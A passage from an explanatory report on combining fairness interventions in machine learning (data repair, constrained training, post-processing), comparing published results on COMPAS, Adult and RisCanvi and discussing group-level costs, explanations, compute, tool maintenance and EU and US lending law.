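The first row is the most surprising, because the constraint still had disparity to remove. The ratio even got slightly worse on the bank marketing data. Yet the same constraints worked reasonably well in pipelines without data repair. One possible explanation is that the software measured the constraint on the reweighed records, where a real gap can disappear. Reject option classification, which changes borderline predictions directly, improved the ratio in all of these cases, so the remaining disparity could be reduced.

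The six-band loan example resembles the second row. Reweighing raises the ratio from 0.25 to 1, and adding multipliers tuned for the original file raises it to 2.8. This is a severe overcorrection, but it would go unnoticed in a report that counts every ratio above 0.8 as a pass.

The results varied by dataset. In a neural network trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the original ratio was below 0.3 and reweighing could not raise it above 0.8. Further interventions made that model fairer, but those pipelines also included post-processing. On COMPAS, reweighing alone was enough for an XGBoost model whose original ratio was about 0.8.

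Nagireddy and colleagues describe these results as initial. They discuss pipelines with repair separately from those without it, although a lender would want to compare repair plus the constraint with the constraint alone at the same accuracy. The results are good evidence that developers should measure disparity after reweighing before adding anything else. The experiment tested only the two versions of the reductions method, so it does not show that every constraint will fail after reweighing.

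### Comparing each pair with its parts

Farayola and colleagues report figures for each method alone and for every pair, so readers can calculate the contrasts directly. After cleaning, COMPAS had 5,278 people and RisCanvi had 2,885. Each of the ten runs used 70% of the records for training.

The table shows absolute gaps in selection rates. With no intervention, the gap was 0.250 on COMPAS and 0.059 on RisCanvi. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. "Against better part" is the gap with both methods combined minus the smaller of the two gaps with one method alone, so a negative number means the combination left a smaller gap than either method did alone. The interaction is the contrast defined in the section on testing.

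| Data | Pair | Repair only | In-processing only | Both | Against better part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reweighing, reductions | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 | −0.003 | +0.150 |
| COMPAS | Reweighing, adversarial | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.061 | +0.008 | +0.161 |
| COMPAS | Impact remover, reductions | 0.284 | 0.036 | 0.055 | +0.019 | −0.015 |
| COMPAS | Impact remover, adversarial | 0.284 | 0.053 | 0.009 | −0.044 | −0.078 |
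| RisCanvi | Reweighing, reductions | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.058 | +0.012 | −0.011 |
| RisCanvi | Reweighing, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.064 | +0.018 | +0.013 |
| RisCanvi | Impact remover, reductions | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.135 | +0.056 | +0.033 |
| RisCanvi | Impact remover, adversarial | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.076 | +0.012 | −0.008 |

Two of the eight pairs had a smaller gap than either of their methods alone, and one of those gaps was smaller by only 0.003. The disparate impact remover followed by adversarial debiasing was the one clear success. This pair reduced the COMPAS gap to 0.009, although the remover alone had increased it from 0.250 to 0.284. The pair's accuracy was 67%, compared with 66% for adversarial debiasing alone and 68% with no intervention.

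The two methods may have blocked different routes to the same disparity. Full repair removes group differences from each feature, but a model that still has race as an input can use it to recover the difference in labels. Adversarial debiasing discourages the model from doing so. Farayola and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the same pair gave no benefit on RisCanvi.

The disparate impact remover followed by the reductions method worsened fairness the most. On RisCanvi, each method alone increased the gap from 0.059 to about 0.08, and the pair increased it to 0.135. Accuracy rose from 72% to 73%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred this model to the unmodified one.

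The pairs look better on COMPAS if the goal is equal true positive rates. All four had a smaller gap in those rates than either method used by itself. For example, the remover followed by the reductions method had a gap of 0.038, compared with 0.281 and 0.080 for the two methods alone. On RisCanvi, no pair had a smaller gap in true positive or false positive rates than the better of its two methods.

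The COMPAS pairs are harder to compare with the unmodified model on this measure. The published gaps for the unmodified model are 0.025 in true positive rates and 0.18 in false positive rates. At that model's accuracy and the usual COMPAS base rates, those gaps would produce a selection-rate gap of only about 0.15, well below the published 0.250. The 0.025 may be a misprint for 0.25.

Some of these results could also be due to chance. A RisCanvi test set has about 870 people, so the original gap of 0.059 was less than twice its standard error on any one split, and there may have been little real disparity to correct. A COMPAS test set has about 1,580 people. On independent samples of that size, a model with no true gap would show an average absolute gap of about 0.02. The result of 0.009 is lower, which suggests that positive and negative gaps cancelled in the average or that the ten runs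 shared a test set. The pair's advantage of 0.044 is promising but needs confirmation on other splits.

Farayola and colleagues also fixed the settings, using full repair for the disparate impact remover, an adversary weight of 0.2, and at most 20 iterations for the reductions method. The reductions method used logistic regression while adversarial debiasing used a neural network, so differences between the in-processing methods partly reflect the choice of model. Some pipelines have identical figures with and without reweighing, so the weights may have had no effect.

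Farayola and colleagues conclude that integrated approaches consistently outperform single techniques. Most of the support for this comes from pipelines with post-processing. On RisCanvi, equalised odds post-processing alone reduced the selection-rate gap to 0.016, while the best pair of repair and in-processing left a gap of 0.058. All five pipelines they select as the best overall trade-offs on one or both datasets include post-processing. By their own definition, the remover followed by adversarial debiasing also qualifies as a best trade-off on COMPAS, because no other pipeline had a smaller selection-rate gap.

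Adding post-processing does not reliably improve a constrained model either. In an ablation, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with an in-processing method until disparity fell below a chosen threshold, then applied post-processing. On ACSIncome and ENEM (Brazilian exam data), the combination usually performed between the two methods alone, with slight improvements in some cases.

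### Images and text

Data repair for images and text often means balancing the examples, because there are no columns of values, such as income, to adjust. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) balanced image datasets so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. Models trained on the balanced data still exaggerated the association between labels and gender as much as models trained on the unbalanced data. Balancing the labels does not change the many unlabelled details in images, such as other objects in the scene, that can act as proxies for gender.

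Wang and colleagues then used an adversary to remove gender information from the network's internal representations. This reduced the exaggeration on two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of actions, while keeping most of the accuracy. The result is an early argument for intervening during training when balanced data is not enough. It doesn't show that balancing is necessary when an adversary is used.

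For text, *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) introduced a form of balanced training aimed at equal opportunity. It worked best when combined with a model that takes the writer's demographic group as an input, and this combination outperformed the other methods tested, including adversarial training. Because this model sets no limit on disparity, the result supports the broader idea of combining a data method with a suitable model, not repair followed by a constraint specifically.

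Both studies predate today's large models, and neither shows how combining the two methods would work on them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) summarises later studies of image and text methods, which found that gaps between groups can shrink because results get worse for some or all groups.

### Language models and conventional methods

Developers can now give a table of records to a large language model by turning each row into text. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with conventional methods on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit data. They tested eight conventional methods from all stages of training and eight ways of choosing examples for the prompt. Each prompt included 16 labelled people, and GPT-4o-mini made the predictions.

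On average, the conventional methods had 48% smaller selection-rate gaps than the language models, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons. Li and colleagues repeated the test on the Adult dataset with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the conventional methods kept their advantage. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so this ranking may be out of date.

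Some of the more favourable results in earlier work on prompting are due to the test data. Several researchers had used artificial test sets with equal numbers of records from each group and with each label. On the Adult dataset, Li and colleagues found an average selection-rate gap between men and women of 0.074 with balanced test records and 0.162 with test records in their natural proportions. Balancing can be a useful repair for training data, but in test data it can hide the disparity that real applicants would face.

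In one part of the experiment, Li and colleagues tested data repair directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, on the full training data and then again after each of three repairs. The repairs reduced the average selection-rate gap by about 40% for both models. They lowered accuracy, in relative terms, by 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The average conceals large differences between tasks. These are the gaps for GPT-4o-mini with and without correlation tuning, the repair that changes some entries in the group column:

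| Task | Fine-tuning on original data | Fine-tuning after correlation tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Adult, race | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.224 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.432 | 0.117 |
| Credit, sex | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Credit, age | 0.057 | 0.053 |

The repair removed most of the gap on COMPAS and almost none on Adult. Another repair, which uses linear regression to remove the part of each feature associated with the group, reduced the gap for sex on Adult to 0.017, but accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate on this dataset, so some of the average improvement came from a model that had lost much of its ability to identify high earners.

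Fine-tuned models significantly outperformed the conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 fairness comparisons. Li and colleagues did not add a fairness constraint to the fine-tuning, so their experiment covers ordinary training and repair alone, but not a constraint alone or repair combined with a constraint.

Their conventional results suggest why someone might want to run the missing experiment, which would combine correlation tuning with adversarial debiasing. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, adversarial debiasing reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.181 to 0.048, while correlation tuning reduced it to 0.133. But adversarial debiasing raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.096 to 0.218, while correlation tuning lowered it to 0.028. On COMPAS, also by sex, adversarial debiasing increased the selection-rate gap from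 0.284 to 0.348, while correlation tuning reduced it to 0.060. The two methods have different weaknesses, but combining them might not offset those weaknesses.

### Which pairs helped

The experiments agree most clearly that reweighing adds little when followed by the reductions method. Nagireddy and colleagues found no improvement where disparity remained after reweighing. In Farayola and colleagues' results, the combination beat the better of the two methods alone by 0.003 on COMPAS and lost to it by 0.012 on RisCanvi. This fits how the methods work, since both change how much errors count for each group, and the reductions method can set those weights itself.

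The three pairs that clearly had smaller selection-rate gaps than either of their methods alone all began with a repair that changes features. Two are from Ghai and colleagues, and the third is the disparate impact remover with adversarial debiasing on COMPAS. These repairs alter the information available to the model, which reweighing cannot do. But they are risky, since the worst result, the gap of 0.135 on RisCanvi, also came from the disparate impact remover.

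The size of the original disparity also seems to matter. Farayola and colleagues got their strongest result on the dataset with a gap of 0.250, and none of their pairs helped on the one with a gap of 0.059. Nagireddy and colleagues also saw little change from a second step when the original ratio was above 0.6. A large disparity leaves more room for improvement, but three of the four pairs tested on COMPAS still didn't meaningfully reduce the selection-rate gap beyond what the better single method achieved.

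These experiments are not fully independent, because all three teams used COMPAS and relied at least partly on AIF360. A quirk of the data or the software could therefore affect several results at once. None of the teams tuned the single methods and the pairs equally and then compared their accuracy at the same limit on disparity. Even in the best result, the adversary weight of 0.2 may have been too low, and a stronger adversary might have closed the COMPAS gap without any data repair.

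## What a combined pipeline costs and who pays

A gap between groups can shrink because one group gets better decisions, because the other gets worse ones, or because both get worse by different amounts. To tell these apart, Ghai and colleagues recorded results for each group as they increased the number of interventions from zero to three. Their averages pool data repair, in-processing and post-processing, so they show how adding fairness steps in general affects each group, not how repair followed by a constraint does.

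### Results for each group

| Measure | No intervention | Three interventions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, privileged group | 69% | 61% |
| F1 score, unprivileged group | 63% | 49% |
| Selection rate, privileged group | 46% | about 50% |
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 34% | 44% |

The unprivileged group received more favourable predictions, but predictions about its members became less reliable. Its F1 score fell by 14 points, compared with 8 for the privileged group, so the gap between the groups widened from 6 to 12 points. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount in both groups. As with the overall averages, the changing mix of methods may explain part of the decline.

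The errors moved in opposite directions. As the number of interventions grew, false negative rates rose more often for the privileged group, and false positive rates rose more often for the unprivileged group. The six-band loan example follows the same pattern. Here are the expected errors per 500 applicants in each group:

| Method | Creditworthy but refused, privileged | Creditworthy but refused, unprivileged | Not creditworthy but approved, privileged | Not creditworthy but approved, unprivileged |
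|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 | 80 | 130 | 30 |
| Reweighing alone | 140 | 35 | 40 | 85 |
| Reweighing and fixed multipliers | 210 | 11 | 10 | 141 |

Reweighing approves 45 more creditworthy unprivileged applicants but refuses 110 more creditworthy privileged ones. The second correction has a much worse trade-off. It approves another 24 creditworthy unprivileged applicants, refuses another 70 creditworthy privileged ones, and lends to 56 more unprivileged people who will not repay. Those 56 loans raise the unprivileged group's selection rate, but borrowers who default can end up with debts and a damaged credit record, so the higher rate overstates what the group has gained.

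Total approvals can change too. In Ghai and colleagues' results, the overall selection rate rose by 2 percentage points with two interventions and by 7 with three. They advise caution about adding a third intervention where the number of favourable outcomes is fixed, as in hiring. Similarly, if a lender has money for 450 loans and its new model approves 520 people, it must raise the thresholds, which can undo the correction.

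### Levelling down

On the Adult data, Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 interventions, single and combined, that narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women. Ten of them raised the false negative rate of at least one group. In five of those ten, the rate fell for women and rose for men. The other three interventions lowered it for both. Women usually have the higher false negative rate on this dataset. If they did here, the men's rate must have risen in all ten cases for the gap to narrow.

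*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for fairness achieved by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. Suppose a lender approves 240 of 300 creditworthy privileged applicants (80%) and 60% of creditworthy unprivileged ones. It could meet equal opportunity by refusing 60 more of the creditworthy privileged applicants. Both rates would then be 60%, but no unprivileged applicant would be better off.

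The paper attributes the problem to how fairness is measured. If a fairness measure covers only how performance or outcomes are distributed between groups, a correction can target only that distribution. The paper argues that this defeats the field's purpose of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups, and that researchers do not currently measure and report what is needed to justify levelling down. It proposes a framework based on harms instead.

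Ghai and colleagues suggest that a fall in accuracy or F1 may not be a real loss if past discrimination has corrupted the labels, because both metrics then measure agreement with that discrimination. Suppose 200 unprivileged applicants are creditworthy, but the lender's file records only 150 of them as creditworthy. A model that approves exactly those 150 has an F1 score of 1 against the recorded labels and 0.86 against the true ones. If the lender switched to a model that approved all 200, the recorded score would fall from 1 to 0.86, while the true score would rise from 0.86 to 1.

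The reply does not apply to every error. If past officers were too strict with the unprivileged group, the favourable labels they gave its members are probably sound, so refusing more of those people does real harm. The reply is also weaker when the label records repayment rather than an officer's opinion, although repayment records can leave out people the lender refused. A lender can separate these cases by counting, for each group, the people with a favourable label whom the old model approved and the new one refuses.

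### Effects on individual applicants

Ghai and colleagues found mixed effects on individual fairness. With more interventions, consistency improved slightly, but the Theil index got worse. Consistency measures how often people get the same prediction as their five nearest neighbours in the data. The Theil index measures how unequally a model distributes benefits. In AIF360's version, a wrongly refused person has a benefit of 0, a correctly classified person 1, and a wrongly approved person 2.

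Consistency and the Theil index can disagree completely. A lender that refuses everyone in the loan file has perfect consistency, but its Theil index is about 0.60, compared with 0.13 for the credit-check model and 0 for a perfect predictor. Better consistency may therefore mean only that the model distinguishes less between people. Comparing applicants directly is more informative. In the six-band example, reweighing approves unprivileged applicants with a 45% chance of repaying and refuses privileged ones with a 55% chance.

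Fairness steps can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) compared how often models trained with the same method gave conflicting predictions for the same person. Most mitigation methods produced more of these conflicts than ordinary training did.

The reductions method adds randomness by design. In the credit-check example, it rejects about 90 of the 280 privileged applicants who pass the check, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other 190. Repairing the data instead doesn't remove this randomness, because the repair that equalised the number of passes also picked its 90 applicants at random.

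### Explaining a decision

A lender that tells applicants why it refused them needs explanations that match what its model does. Nagireddy and colleagues tested how well explanations match the model using LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate how much each feature contributed. They scored the explanations for faithfulness, which is high if removing the features that LIME rates as important affects the model's performance a lot and removing the others affects it little.

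Adding fairness interventions made the LIME explanations less faithful. Data repair alone reduced faithfulness the least, and further steps reduced it more. Among pipelines without repair, those with both in-processing and post-processing had the largest decline. The explanations covered only ten randomly chosen people per dataset, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The lower scores could also mean that LIME explains corrected models poorly, a problem other explanation methods might not share.

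They also followed the explanation for one black defendant in the COMPAS data through three steps. In the original model, being black slightly raised the predicted chance of reoffending. After reweighing, race mattered more and lowered the predicted chance, and this effect grew with each later step. The effects of other features, such as age and prior offences, kept the same direction. The fairness steps had offset the disparity by making the model rely more on race. If a loan model worked the same way, an honest explanation to a rejected applicant from the privileged group might have to include their group as a factor.

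### Computing time and maintenance

Reweighing takes almost no compute, since it only counts groups and labels. The compute a constraint adds depends on the method. *Different Horses for Different Courses* found that, at default settings, adversarial debiasing took about as long as ordinary training, while the prejudice remover was much slower.

Tuning multiplies this computation. The grid of five repair levels and five constraint settings described earlier has 20 models with a constraint and 5 without. If the reductions method runs for all 50 of Fairlearn's default rounds for each constrained model, the grid needs 20 × 50 + 5 = 1,005 training runs. Without repair, the same constraint settings need only 201. Repeating the full grid on 50 random splits takes 50,250 runs, which is about 14 hours at one second per run and five weeks at one minute per run. The computation is trivial for a logistic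 regression on 1,000 applicants, but not for a large model that the lender retrains every month.

Software maintenance is a longer-term cost. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) examined 62 open-source fairness tools and found that developers were actively maintaining only 32% of them as of 2024, even by the lenient standard of one code change in the past year. About half of the active tools supported in-processing. A lender that uses one package for data repair and another for the fairness constraint needs both to stay maintained and compatible with each other.

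### Tracing a fault to one step

A developer knows where to look when a single method fails, but two steps can each work correctly and still fail in combination. In tests by Ghai and colleagues, a three-step pipeline of optimised pre-processing, the Gerry Fair classifier and reject option classification appeared in the top ten across their measures more often than any other pipeline. Replacing only the last step with equalised odds post-processing produced the pipeline that appeared most often in the bottom ten.

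Nagireddy and colleagues' software measures performance, fairness and explanations after every step, which makes it easier to see when a problem appeared, though not necessarily what caused it. In the six-band example, the disparity reverses only after the constraint is applied, so the constraint looks responsible. But removing either step would solve the problem, and the mistake was reusing the old multipliers.

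To find such a mistake, the lender has to keep the original and repaired files, the weights, the multipliers and the random seeds, and be able to rerun the pipeline with each step switched off in turn. Better documentation would also help, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for each mitigation method, covering its design choices and constraints. For a combined pipeline, the most useful entries would be what input the method requires and whether it uses existing row weights.

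### What teams use

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. Over 70% were for learning or exploration. The other 60 addressed practical tasks such as credit approval, disease prediction and restaurant inspections.

Among the practical projects that tried to reduce bias, in-processing accounted for 44.8% of the approaches, pre-processing for 37.9% and post-processing for 17.2%. Pre-processing was more common at first, but in-processing later became more common. The shares add up to about 100% even though one project can use several methods, so they appear to count uses of methods, not projects. We therefore can't tell from them how many teams combined data repair with a fairness constraint.

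Many of these teams may not have been ready to test a combination. Only about 17% of the practical projects directly used a library's group fairness metrics, while 83% used or adapted basic quantities such as the number of false positives. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' pages. Users often asked which method to choose, what fairness meant in their situation, and how to check the result. The sample covers only public code, so banks and other companies with private software may work differently.

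### Ordinary data preparation as a substitute

Teams already scale features, fill in missing values and balance classes, so choosing carefully among these steps could require fewer resources than adding a specialised repair or constraint. *Fairness on a budget, across the board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in 5,940 training runs on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The study applied one practice at a time and repeated each experiment 20 times.

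The benefits depended on the data and the model. Keeping only the most informative features often helped logistic regression but reduced XGBoost's performance. Scaling features to a common range worked best for clustering, which sorts records into groups without using labels. Altering the input data, for example by adding random noise, helped classifiers most consistently. The researchers call this practice mutation testing.

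That last result conflicts with *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), an earlier study of 45 runs by the same researchers, in which mutation testing was among the least effective practices. The earlier study used only random forests and one protected attribute per dataset. It found significant improvements on all three fairness measures for German Credit and on none for Adult. The larger study is stronger evidence, but the conflict suggests that a team should test any of these practices on its own data before adopting it.

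The cost figures in both studies need care. Parziale and colleagues divide the loss in performance by the change in a fairness measure:

cost-effectiveness = (performance before − performance after) / (disparity after − disparity before)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.08, the ratio is −0.02 / −0.10 = 0.2. If accuracy instead falls to 0.78 and the gap rises to 0.28, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.10, which is also 0.2. A pipeline that improves both measures can therefore get the same score as one that worsens both. Very small changes in disparity also produce huge ratios, such as −101 for feature selection with XGBoost on Adult. The separate changes in performance and disparity are more useful, and Parziale and colleagues recommend examining them too.

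Both studies compared ordinary preparation only with an untreated model, so they cannot show that it can replace data repair or fairness constraints. In 2024, Voria and colleagues proposed a more relevant experiment that would compare the best ordinary preparation steps with standard data repair, but their paper is a plan and has no results. The experiment would also leave out fairness constraints. In the meantime, it makes sense to try ordinary preparation first because it adds little work, since the team has to choose some version of these steps anyway.

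### Legal limits

Every method discussed here needs the protected attribute during training. Some, including the disparate impact remover, also need it for each new applicant. Reweighing, the reductions method and adversarial debiasing can produce a model that makes decisions without it, though often with lower accuracy or a larger remaining gap. The lender must therefore check separately whether it may legally use the attribute to build the model and whether it may legally use it to decide on an application.

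In July 2026, the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act, providing a legal basis for processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender comparing men with women does not need Article 4a.

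The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems may process such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The AI Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender may have to explain why it needs real data on ethnic origin for the repair, the constraint or both. It should not assume that permission to correct bias during development also covers a repair that uses each new applicant's ethnic origin. Many other duties for high-risk systems will apply later than planned, in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

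In the United States, federal credit rules have moved away from judging lenders by group outcomes. The consumer finance regulator's final rule, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the regulator now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule also prohibits or restricts special credit programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

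Lenders still have legal reasons to reduce disparities after these changes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many home loans, and under some state laws. Courts may also reject the federal rule, according to a former official of the regulator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. A mortgage lender may therefore have to limit disparities between groups while avoiding different treatment of individual applicants. Explicit group thresholds, or a repair that changes an applicant's score according to race, carry the clearest risk. The law is less clear about lenders that use the protected attribute only in training, not in the final model.
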